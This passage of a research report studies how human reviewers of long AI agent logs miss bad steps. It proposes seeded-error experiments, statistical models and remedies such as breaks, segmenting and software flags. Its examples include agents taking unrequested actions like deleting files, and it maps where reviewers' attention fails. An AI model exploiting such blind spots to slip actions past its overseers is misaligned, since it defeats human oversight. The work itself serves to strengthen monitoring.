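Nobody has measured whether reviewers look in these places, and the reading order that Zhou and colleagues observed suggests they may not. Evidence between the fault and the symptom often lies in the middle of the log, which readers skim once and may never reach on their second pass. People can overlook evidence even while supervising the agent, as some did when Magentic-UI estimated a ticket price.

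People had already marked the decisive mistake in each of the same 88 runs. Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier in 37 of them, by a median of three steps. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and people had marked the later step that acted on it. They may have overlooked the assumption, but their task was to find the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, not the origin of the mistake.

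Wang and colleagues did not have a human check the language model's labels, which is a large caveat to all of their figures. Most of the runs were also short, so the figures provide little evidence about logs of several hundred steps.

### Claims from agent logs and claims by analogy

No published study appears to report how often people miss bad steps at different positions in an agent log. The closest is the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 people supervised simulated agents that made a mistake early, midway or late in a task. It compared checking at intervals with checking only at the end. Checking at intervals reduced the total time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came midway, but added 4.5% when it came late. These figures mostly reflect how much work the agent had to redo. Participants also clicked on the step they thought was the first wrong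 one, so the data might show where they misidentified it.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People check the result first, then read from the beginning | Agent logs, with eight participants |
| People pass over early mistakes because they expect the agent to fix them | Agent logs, in three trials |
| Many failures start early, and the log often contains evidence against the error | Agent logs, labelled by a language model |
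| Critical errors often come in the middle or later in customer-service and coding runs | Agent logs, labelled by people |
| Misses are most common in the middle | Inference from the observed reading order |
| People miss more in the last part than in the first | Analogy with code review, where the effect was clear for one of two defects |
| Finding one error makes people miss the next | Analogy with radiology, with no sign of it in code review |
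| Misses increase steadily towards the end | Analogy with laboratory vigilance tasks |

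## How to measure the decline in trajectory review

Direct evidence would require an experiment in which the researchers know where every bad step is. In ordinary work, people may flag fewer problems over time because there are fewer to find, not because they have become less vigilant. This apparently happened in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of about 3 million mammogram readings. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings at the first three positions in a batch, but only 3.8 per 1,000 after position 66. Their estimated hit rate barely changed, from 88.7% at position 10 to 87.7% at position 60, and misses per reading did not increase.

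Seeded errors, which are known bad steps placed in a trajectory on purpose, avoid this problem because the researchers decide where they go.

### Seeding the errors

The researchers should start with real trajectories in which the agent succeeded. The failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated averaged 7.6 errors each, and a reviewer who flagged one of these would appear to raise a false alarm. Successful runs can contain errors too, so the researchers should have several annotators check them first and exclude from scoring any step on which the annotators disagree.

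The seeded errors should resemble mistakes agents actually make. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes one possible source, a collection of 1,259 traces of agents doing web browsing, document editing and similar work, with 1,403 labelled errors. The labels mark where each error began and whether the agent recovered from it.

Later steps also have to be consistent with the error. If the agent adds the Harlow credit note instead of subtracting it, the budget sheet and the final message must contain the wrong total as well. Artificial errors can be resolved too quickly. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes a training collection in which the agent notices and fixes each injected error immediately. Those trajectories average 3.8 steps, while the median error in the paper's own test set spans 17 steps.

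Errors placed early and late in a trajectory must be equally hard to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. If an experiment put the four-point errors early and the two-point errors late, detection would fall by 26 percentage points even if the reviewers stayed equally vigilant.

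A pilot study can help match the errors only roughly. If 30 fresh reviewers each look for an error and 80% find it, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A safer method is to place the same error early for some reviewers and late for others, as Fregnan and colleagues did by swapping two files of code. The longer Harlow job would suit this method because the agent deals with one supplier at a time. The researchers could swap two suppliers' sections while keeping each error the same distance from the evidence against it.

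A small experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) shows why swapping matters. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find 36 errors inserted into an agent-written paper and its code. Everyone received the same version, which was fine for comparing people with and without an AI auditing tool. But if they had missed more errors towards the end, nobody could have told whether they missed them because those errors were harder or because they came later.

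The experiment should include both wrong steps and unrequested steps, matched so that fresh reviewers catch about the same share of each. Otherwise, detection might decline more steeply for one kind only because that kind was harder to spot. When reviewers start requiring more evidence before they flag a step, their detection rate falls more for subtle errors than for obvious ones.

### Varying position, length and minutes separately

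Researchers can separate the effect of an error's position in the log from the effect of time on task by having some reviewers read other logs first and others start partway through the log. The table shows when each group would reach two seeded errors in a 120-step log, at 15 seconds a step.

| Group | Reaches step 20 | Reaches step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at step 1 | After 5 minutes | After 25 minutes |
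| Reads other logs for 20 minutes, then starts at step 1 | After 25 minutes | After 45 minutes |
| Starts at step 81 | Never | After 5 minutes |

Comparing detection at step 100 across the three groups shows the effect of time on task, because the error and its position are the same in all three. Comparing step 20 in the second group with step 100 in the first shows the effect of position, because both groups have been reading for 25 minutes by then.

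People who start at step 81 have less to remember, and they haven't seen any instruction the user gave at step 12, so the error at step 100 must be recognizable from the original request or from steps after 80. Even then, the comparison between the first two groups is less confounded, because both read the whole log.

The experiment also needs to separate the effect of time from the effect of step count, because the fatigue models described earlier count items reviewed, regardless of how long each one takes. Half of the second group could spend their first 20 minutes reviewing 40 long steps, and the other half could spend them reviewing 160 short ones. Both halves would start the main log after the same amount of time, but one would have judged four times as many steps.

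To test whether a log's total length affects how well people review it, researchers could add 120 harmless steps to the end of some logs and tell reviewers the total number of steps before they start. All reviewers would have read the same amount by step 100, so if those with the longer logs missed more problems there, they would probably be rationing their attention.

People drop out of long sessions. Fregnan and colleagues therefore limited the review in their experiment to five files, although they expected a larger effect with more. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 remained in the analysis. If the least attentive reviewers leave early, those who remain will show less decline than a typical reviewer would, so researchers should pay people to finish and report how many didn't.

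Reviewers shouldn't learn during the session whether their flags were right. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute task in which the standardized fall in sensitivity was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it.

### The regression model

Each time a reviewer reaches a seeded error, they either flag it or miss it. A mixed-effects logistic regression can use all of these results together:

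log odds of a hit = b₀ + b₁ × minutes elapsed + b₂ × steps read + b₃ × relative position + b₄ × time per step + reviewer + error

The log odds are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the chance of a hit. Relative position is the step's number divided by the length of the log. Each coefficient gives the effect of one variable with the others held constant.

| Coefficient | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Negative for minutes elapsed | Detection falls with time on task, as a vigilance decrement would predict |
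| Negative for steps read | Detection falls with the number of steps judged, perhaps because of habituation or because reviewers learn that errors are rare |
| Negative for relative position | Errors near the end of a log are harder to catch even for a fresh reviewer |
| Positive for time per step | People who read more slowly catch more, so time pressure probably costs hits |

For example, a coefficient of −0.018 for minutes elapsed would lower the hit rate from 80% to 70% over half an hour, if nothing else changed.

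The last two terms in the equation are random intercepts, which allow some reviewers to be better than others and some errors to be harder to catch. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* uses logic puzzles to explain why a model should include intercepts for items as well as people. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about all puzzles of a certain kind, not only the ones they used. Hossain and colleagues included random intercepts for participants and scenarios in their approval experiment. In *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, He and Lee (2022) recommend a separate error effect for each condition when researchers can't reuse errors across positions.

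The coefficient for time per step is the hardest to interpret. Reviewers linger on a step when they suspect an error, so the time spent on the seeded step is partly a result of detecting the error. The model should instead use the average time on the good steps just before it. If tired reviewers speed up and miss more errors as a result, holding speed constant removes part of the estimated decline, so researchers should fit the model with and without this term. Setting a time limit on some randomly chosen logs would give better evidence of whether speed itself causes misses.

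The equation also assumes that the log odds change in a straight line, which would hide a steep drop in the first 15 minutes or a dip in the middle of the log. In a study of longer mammogram sessions, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues let the slope for recalls and reading time change at the 20th and 40th cases. A log study could similarly let the slope for minutes elapsed change at set points, and treat the beginning, middle and end of the log as separate categories.

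### Recording false alarms

So far, the model uses only bad steps, so it can't separate a loss of sensitivity from a rising criterion. The researchers also need a record of every good step that reviewers flag. They can then fit one model to both good and bad steps, replacing the log odds with z, the normal-curve conversion used to calculate d′. In that model, d′ is the difference between bad and good steps, and its change per minute is the loss of sensitivity.

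However, reviewers may raise almost no false alarms, in which case a rising criterion can again look like lost sensitivity. If a reviewer raises none, d′ can't be calculated because z(0) is minus infinity.

The usual fix is to add half a response to the hits and the false alarms, and one to the number of steps of each kind. If someone flags five of six bad steps and none of 100 good ones, this gives

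hit rate = 5.5 ÷ 7 = 79%

false alarm rate = 0.5 ÷ 101 = 0.5%

d′ = 0.79 + 2.58 = 3.37

With 1,000 good steps instead of 100, the same perfect record would give a d′ of 4.08. The correction makes d′ possible to calculate, but the result depends heavily on the number of good steps. Early and late periods must therefore contain the same number of good steps, and combining reviewers in one model is better than correcting each person's score.

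Getting more false alarms would be better still. The researchers could include lures, which are good steps that look bad, such as a deletion the user had asked for. They could also ask for a confidence rating on a sample of steps, which would pick up suspicions too weak for a flag. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) suggests changing the instructions or rewards so that people respond more readily. This would make d′ easier to measure, but the reviewers' criterion would no longer be the one they use at work.

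### Telling a skipped step from a misjudged one

If the interface keeps each step closed until the reviewer clicks on it, a log of the clicks can show whether they skipped a bad step or opened it and let it pass:

hit rate = share of bad steps opened × share of opened bad steps flagged

Early in the session, reviewers might open 95% of the bad steps and flag 84% of those, for a hit rate of 80%. If they later opened only 83% and still flagged 84% of those, the hit rate would be 70%. Their judgement of the steps they opened would be as good as before, so reminding them to read every step might help more than training them to recognize errors.

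Having to click might itself encourage skipping. Fregnan and colleagues instead recorded which files were fully or partly visible on the screen, which disturbs the reader less but doesn't show what they read. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the important words and for how long, but it can't prove that they understood the step, because people can move their eyes over a line while thinking about something else.

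A few factual questions about each run could help measure the decline. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each agent run, such as which files it had produced. Those participants could look up the answers. In a vigilance study, reviewers would answer from memory and see the questions only after finishing the log, so that the questions didn't prompt them to read more carefully.

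### How many reviewers the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hit rate from 80% at an early position to 70% at a late one, using the conventional 5% significance level. The number of results needed at each position is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. With hit rates of 0.8 and 0.7, this gives (1.200 + 0.511)² ÷ 0.01, or about 293 seeded errors per position. This total counts an error once for each reviewer who is shown it, so one error shown to 50 reviewers counts as 50.

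The formula treats every result as independent, but results from the same person tend to be alike because some reviewers are more careful than others. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results from each person at each position and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those results are. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) used a correlation of only 0.002 within batches of 40 women, which raised their target from 501,361 women per group to 546,890.

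With six errors per reviewer at each position and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, which raises the target to about 440 errors per position, or 74 reviewers. The 0.1 is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured this correlation for log review. If different people reviewed the early and late errors, each position would need its own 74 reviewers.

If the same people review both positions, 74 reviewers in total are enough, and fewer may be enough, because differences in reviewers' skill at spotting errors affect both positions and cancel out in the comparison. The design effect becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′, where ρ′ is the correlation between one person's results at different positions.

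| ρ′ | Design effect | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44 |

The last row assumes that all reviewers decline by about the same amount. The more their declines vary, the more reviewers the study needs.

A smaller decline would take far more people to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take between 164 and 274 reviewers. Detecting a one-point fall, like the one in the mammogram study, would take about 16,300 errors per position and at least 2,400 reviewers, so an experiment with 74 people could easily miss it.

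Many existing studies are too small to detect even a ten-point fall. The six radiology experiments reanalysed in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) had between 8 and 22 readers each. Fregnan and colleagues calculated that they needed 92 participants to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, but by the formula above, a change of that size, such as from 50% to 60%, would need about 387 in each group. With 106 people in total, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points, so the nine-point difference they found for the missing "break" statement is weak evidence that position doesn't matter for that kind of defect.

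These formulas also leave out differences between the errors. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that most power formulas don't cover experiments that give a sample of items to a sample of people. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* recommends simulation instead. The researchers would invent data with a ten-point decline, fit the regression, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the analysis detects the decline in 800 of 1,000 runs, the design has 80% power. The simulation would also show how many different errors to write. Twelve would be enough to give each reviewer a full set, but drawing each set from a pool of several dozen would make it safer to generalize to other errors.

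### Reviewers who expect to find errors

The main threat to this experiment is that seeding errors makes them more common than they are in real logs. At a prevalence of 2%, 12 errors require 600 steps, which take two and a half hours to read at 15 seconds each. Putting the same 12 errors in a one-hour session of 240 steps raises the prevalence to 5%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.71 who adjusts their criterion to minimize mistakes, that change alone would raise the hit rate from 47% to 61%.

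Participants also know they are in a study and may guess that someone has planted errors. A log study could wait until afterwards to tell them about the errors, as Fregnan and colleagues did, but participants who find several similar errors, such as three deleted folders, will probably realize that they were planted.

Laboratory hit rates may therefore be too high. The measured decline may also be too small if the criterion rises less when errors are common, as it did in Baddeley and Colquhoun's disc experiment. Running the study at both 2% and 5% prevalence would show how much this matters. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying prevalence in future approval studies for a similar reason.

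A partial solution is to seed errors at a very low rate in people's ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Fourteen radiologists agreed to take part without knowing which cases had been seeded. The seeded cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing one. A company could similarly add altered agent trajectories to its review queue and randomize whether each appears early or late in a reviewer's session. Software handled the ordering in the mammogram order trial, with no extra work for the staff.

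This method is slow. Even the most favourable design above needs about 264 errors at each position, or 528 in total. If each member of a team of 14 received one altered log a week, collecting the data would take about nine months. Evans and colleagues' radiologists saw only about eight test cases each, half of them without cancer. That was too few to measure how any one radiologist changed over a session, and the researchers had to treat the whole practice as a single reader.

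Planting test cases also takes a lot of preparation. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and records, and block the test cases from official reports. With agent logs, someone would have to make sure that flagging a fake deletion doesn't set off a real attempt to restore the files. Reviewers would spend paid time on logs that don't matter, and they might resent the tests if they hadn't agreed to them.

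Finally, seeding can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was a test only when they tried to report it as abnormal, so only those who caught a cancer learned that the case was a test. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested inserted cases in two laboratory experiments. In the first, people's threshold for calling a case abnormal differed from the one they used under ordinary double reading. Neither experiment gave clear evidence of better sensitivity. Reviewers at a company that seeds its review queue might likewise start flagging more readily, and the company would need a comparison group without seeded logs to know whether seeding was the cause.

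## What reduces misses in long reviews

If seeded errors make reviewers flag more readily, a company that worries mainly about misses might seed its review queue for that reason alone, even though the same effect can spoil an experiment.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still treats the cause of the vigilance decrement as an open question, so it is safer to judge a remedy by how well it has worked than by the theory behind it. But hardly anyone has tried these remedies on people reading agent logs.

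### Seeded errors as practice, and feedback

Airports already plant false threats in screeners' ordinary work by inserting pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, a technique called threat image projection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that these false threats appear in about 1% to 4% of images. Screeners see a message when they catch or miss a false threat, and when they raise an alarm on a bag without one, according to *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger).

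The extra targets should counteract the low-prevalence effect. The earlier formula for the best criterion gives a rough estimate of how much this could help a log reviewer with a d′ of 2.71.

| Share of real steps that are bad | Hit rate without seeding | Hit rate if seeding adds two percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 50% |

Seeding helps most when real errors are rarest. It also raises false alarms, from about 0.6 to 1.4 per 250 steps in the first row. These figures are calculated, and airports can't easily check the real benefit because passengers so rarely carry bombs.

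Feedback may also help, as it did in the 18-minute task described earlier. But feedback on a queue with almost no errors also teaches reviewers to expect none. Seeding the queue with known errors partly avoids this problem by giving reviewers more errors to find. It also lets reviewers get feedback on the seeded errors, whereas nobody knows the right answer for most steps in a real log.

One objection is that people may learn to spot the fakes. Buser cites a study in which a third of the false threats looked unrealistic, so a screener could detect some of them from flaws in the image. Similarly, a log reviewer could get better at noticing clumsy seeded deletions but not at noticing the Birch Paper entry.

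Seeded errors are also a poor test of whether a particular person is tiring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a fresh reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss at least one of five about two-thirds of the time. Buser found that measuring one screener's detection with a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 would mean that chance played no part) takes around 100 false threats. With five seeded errors in each 250-step log, a reviewer would need to read 20 logs to reach that number, which would take about 28 hours.

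### Rest breaks and task switches

The best-known claim about breaks is that very short ones are enough. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that people gradually stop keeping a task's goal active in their minds, and that briefly switching to something else reactivates the goal. They divided 84 people into four groups, all doing a repetitive computer task (University of Illinois, *Give Me a Break*, 2011). The session lasted 50 minutes, and two of the groups memorized four digits beforehand, according to a University of Illinois press release. One of those two groups also had to respond to the digits twice during the session, and only that group's performance held steady.

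Later experiments don't support this well. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people and found the same decline with brief task switches as without them. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, had people judge the lengths of lines. Switching goals made no difference in that study either. A first rest break reversed the fall in sensitivity, but a second did not.

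*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared rest with several other activities. A small oval flashed every 1.2 seconds, and people pressed a key if it was slightly further from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, they did one of five things for 1.76 minutes, then returned to the ovals. The table shows their sensitivity (A′) in the periods just before and after the interruption.

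| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Carrying on with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Only the improvement after rest and the decline without an interruption were statistically significant. In a shorter first experiment, watching for letters was no better than continuing the original task. Switching to similar work is therefore a doubtful substitute for rest, and a reviewer who switches from one log to another may not recover at all.

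How people rest could also matter. The resting group saw a countdown to the end of the break. Helton and Russell argue that someone who doesn't know when a break will end has to keep watching for it, which turns the break into another vigilance task.

Rest may have restored people's readiness to respond rather than their ability to tell the ovals apart, because A′ can change when only the criterion has moved. The results also may not carry over to log review, because the task was much faster and 18% of the ovals were targets.

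Other researchers have found that switching to a different demanding task can help. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) tested 45 students on the SART and interrupted some of them for three minutes halfway through. Accuracy fell in the group that carried on, but did not fall significantly in those who watched a landscape film or did a test of conflicting words and colours. The difference between the film group and the group with no break could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues' *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (2016) as evidence that both rest and a different task reduce the decline.

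People's minds wandered more and more in all three of Chen and colleagues' groups. A person can press a key for most digits while their mind wanders, but someone reading a log in that state would take in very little.

The least encouraging result comes from baggage screening, the work that most resembles log review. In a laboratory study, Buser had professional screeners inspect X-ray images for an hour, either straight through or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. The breaks had no effect on detection, because the screeners who worked straight through kept up their performance. Their criterion for reporting a threat shifted over the hour, and they may have felt more distress.

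Two five-minute breaks add only 12% to an 84-minute review, so they are worth taking even if they prevent few misses. They are most likely to help when the reviewer's workload is high, since the performance of the airport screeners described earlier declined only under those conditions.

### Rotation and shared shifts

European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a ten-minute break or switch to another job, such as searching bags by hand. Buser reports that regulators probably based the limit on laboratory vigilance tasks, and thinks airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Sharpe and colleagues want more caution about long monitoring, but acknowledge that the field has no agreed time limits and that researchers still need to compare task rotation with other remedies.

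Rotating log reviewers is harder than rotating baggage screeners, who can hand over between bags without losing information. A reviewer who takes over the longer Harlow log at step 40 has not seen the instruction at step 12. Rotating between logs therefore makes more sense than rotating within them. If a log is too long for one person, whoever takes over should at least read the user's messages from the beginning.

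Sharing a log can also make each person feel less responsible. Sharpe and colleagues warn that each team member may assume a colleague or the AI will catch a failure, although they say there is very little research on this.

### Splitting the log and dividing it between reviewers

A reviewer could read a long log in segments and record a verdict after each one. This should work against satisfaction of search, since a reviewer who finds an error in the second segment still has to judge the third. The pauses would also give reviewers a chance to notice that their minds have wandered.

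However, reviewing short segments may become routine. If 2% of steps contain errors, spread at random, then 60% of 25-step segments have none, compared with 36% of 50-step segments and 8% of 125-step segments. A reviewer who answers "nothing wrong" most of the time could start doing so automatically.

Splitting a log into segments can also hide errors that depend on earlier steps. A reviewer who saw only steps 41 to 60 of the longer Harlow log would find nothing wrong with the Birch Paper entry. Each segment therefore needs a list of the user's instructions and any unresolved questions from earlier steps. The closest test with agents, Zhou and colleagues' experiment on checking at intervals, provides little evidence on whether people missed fewer errors.

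If two people review the same trajectory, the second could start at a different point. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of problems at the start of their reading, falling evenly to 60% by the end, and their misses are independent.

| Reviewers of a 250-step log | Bad steps that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Two, both starting at step 1 | 9.3% |
| Two, the second starting at step 126 and then going back to step 1 | 8.8% |

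Almost all the gain comes from adding a second person. Starting the two reviewers at different points reduces misses by only half a percentage point, even with this large decline. This fits the mammogram trial, where opposite reading orders made no measurable difference. A second person would also help less in practice than the table shows, because real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

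Starting points matter much more when reviewers run out of time. If two people can each read only half of a 250-step log and each catches 80% of the bad steps they read, together they find 48% of all the bad steps when both start at step 1, but 80% when one starts at step 126. Using different starting points might also help when people pay less attention to the end of a document, as they seemed to when reviewing files of code.

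### Asking for fewer approvals

Fewer approval prompts should mean less habituation. If the original Harlow agent had to ask only before changing or deleting something, the office worker would see two requests instead of as many as ten. One would be to delete nine files, which is easy to refuse. The other would be to enter £1,835 in the budget sheet, which looks fine to anyone who hasn't added up the invoices. So fewer prompts would make the unrequested deletion easier to catch but would do little to help the worker notice the wrong figure.

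Fewer prompts did better in Turan's simulation, but only because Turan assumed that reviewers tire quickly. No experiment seems to have varied the number of prompts and counted what people missed.

Removing a prompt also removes a chance to stop the agent. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, the product that stopped to ask before continuing took by far the fewest unrequested actions. Other differences between the products could explain this, but the result is a reason to remove prompts only for actions that are easy to undo.

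### Putting suspicious steps first

Software could score every step and put the most suspicious ones at the top of the reviewer's list. The reviewer would see them while fresh, and should also be more willing to flag a step as bad when one in ten is bad than when one in fifty is. The danger is that the reviewer will miss bad steps in the rest of the log.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad steps when working without software, and 90% of the bad steps that software flags. The table shows the share they catch overall.

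| Hit rate on steps the software did not flag | Software flags 30% of bad steps | Software flags 60% | Software flags 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (reads them as before) | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| 40% (skims them) | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| 0% (never looks) | 27% | 54% | 81% |

If the software finds 90% of the bad steps, the reviewer does slightly better than before even if they ignore every step it didn't flag. If it finds 60%, they do worse than before once they catch fewer than 65% of the bad steps it missed. A drop of that size is plausible. In the chest-scan experiment described earlier, readers who found an obvious nodule spent less time on all the other images, and people become complacent most easily with a tool that is usually right.

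Software finds some kinds of error better than others. A program can list every deletion in a log, but it can't determine which ones the user wanted. Checks that need no judgement can work well. Zhao and colleagues gave small language models a task that required 15 files, and when some were missing, a larger model audited the work and sent the agent instructions for fixing it. One audit raised one small model's average completion rate from 44% to 78%.

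Errors that take judgement to recognise are harder for software to find. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, TRAIL, on which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in raw agent traces. Claude Opus 4.6 did little better at finding the critical step in long coding runs. Newer models may have improved, and marking a step as suspicious is easier than identifying the critical one. But a company should still measure what its own software misses before letting reviewers rely on it.

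Spot-checking the steps that the software did not flag won't make up for weak software. If two of 222 unflagged steps are bad, a random sample of 20 has only a 17% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is still useful for estimating the software's miss rate across many logs. To guard against misses in a single log, the reviewer could read all of it before seeing any flags, but this would lose most of the time the software saves.

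### Interfaces that make evidence easier to find

An interface can gather the evidence that a reviewer would otherwise have to remember, but the results so far are modest. The approval interface that Hossain and colleagues organized by consequence did better than a chronological log, though by a simple calculation the gap could be due to chance. The redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't help people reject more wrong answers.

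Another approach is to make the log easier to search. Zhao and colleagues' program, AgentGUI, shows an agent's reasoning, tool requests and results in visually distinct blocks, with a timeline of how long each activity took and a separate view of the commands the agent ran. Eight people answered questions about two runs of the same agent, using AgentGUI for one and the agent's standard dashboard for the other. The agent had trained an image classifier in one run and tried to improve the instructions for answering medical questions in the other. Half the participants used AgentGUI first.

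| | Standard dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Eight people can be enough to show a difference in speed. Zhao and colleagues' test calculates how often a result at least this large would appear if each person's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight people give 2⁸, or 256, combinations of signs, and the p-value of 0.023 for speed corresponds to six of them. For questions about how the agent had spent its time, the p-value was 0.008, or two in 256. That is the lowest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can give with eight people, and it means all eight were faster on these questions with AgentGUI.

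The accuracy result is less certain because a single score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. If that score belonged to one participant, leaving it out would raise the average to about 84%.

The study also measured something easier than error detection, because participants had a specific question and guidance on where to look for the answer. A reviewer who doesn't suspect the Birch Paper entry has no question to look up. Even if the eight participants had each searched for six seeded errors with each interface, the 48 results per interface would have been enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, such as finding 60% of errors with one and 85% with the other. A short quiz also can't show whether an interface prevents a decline over an hour.

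Faster searching could still reduce misses indirectly. A reviewer who has to trace 20 figures to their sources would save about 18 minutes at the rates in the table, and could use that time to read steps they would otherwise skip.

### What Mitchell and colleagues recommend

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, so developers and employers should have to protect those abilities. Their position paper reports no new experiments. They recommend most of the remedies above and several others. The table compares the main recommendations with the tests on people overseeing agents.

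| Recommendation | Evidence from overseeing agents |
|---|---|
| Interfaces that direct attention | Small studies by Hossain, Grunde-McLaughlin, Zhao and their colleagues, with mixed results |
| Reviewing related actions as a batch | None found on misses; Zhou and colleagues tested checks at intervals, mainly for time |
| Limiting which actions need approval | Turan's simulation only |
| Automatic checks before human review | None found on misses in log review |
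| Seeded errors | Researchers have used them to measure detection, not to improve it |
| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | None found |
| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | None found |
| Tracking review times and approval rates | Yu and colleagues found changes, but couldn't tell whether misses increased |
| Training, and rewarding careful review | None found |

Tracking review times deserves some caution. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that attention may be waning if people review faster while approving just as much. But the mammogram readers described earlier sped up without clearly missing more cancers. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that tracking review times is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the log open to appear slower.

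It is easier to accept, even without a test, that rewarding careful review would reduce misses. A contractor whose pay depends on finishing forty logs by the end of the day has a reason to skim, and showing him a countdown to his next break won't remove that reason.

### A plan for one 250-step log

The plan below is for a reviewer who has to find every bad step in a finished log of 250 steps, each about 80 words long. In the plan, "tested" means researchers have tried something similar with people overseeing agents, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from other work.

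| What the reviewer does | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the user's request and all later instructions onto a sheet that stays in view | 5 minutes | Tested for single approvals, inferred for whole logs |
| Reads every step, in five segments of 50, with the software's flags hidden | 84 minutes | Untested |
| Writes a verdict and any open questions after each segment | 5 minutes | Untested |
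| Keeps reading after finding an error | Included above | Inferred from radiology |
| Rests for five minutes after steps 100 and 200, with a timer | 10 minutes | Inferred from mixed results |
| Reveals the flags and rereads those steps, about 28 of them | 9 minutes | Untested |
| Checks everything the agent deleted, changed or sent against the sheet | 5 minutes | Untested |
| For a costly task, asks a second person to start at step 126 | Another review | Untested on logs, with no gain from reversed order in mammograms |

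One person would need just under two hours. The first rest comes after about 34 minutes of reading, which fits Buser's suggestion for baggage screeners. Fifty-step segments are long enough that most contain an error at 2% prevalence, but short enough to finish in 17 minutes. Seeded errors and rotation are left out because they only make sense across a whole queue of logs.

Many reviewers won't have two hours. A reviewer who has 30 minutes and spends five of them on the instruction sheet can read about 74 steps. They should probably start with the steps that deleted, changed or sent something, then read the flagged steps and the evidence behind them. No study has tested that order either. The reviewer should report the other 176 steps as unread, so that nobody mistakes a partial check for approval of the whole log.
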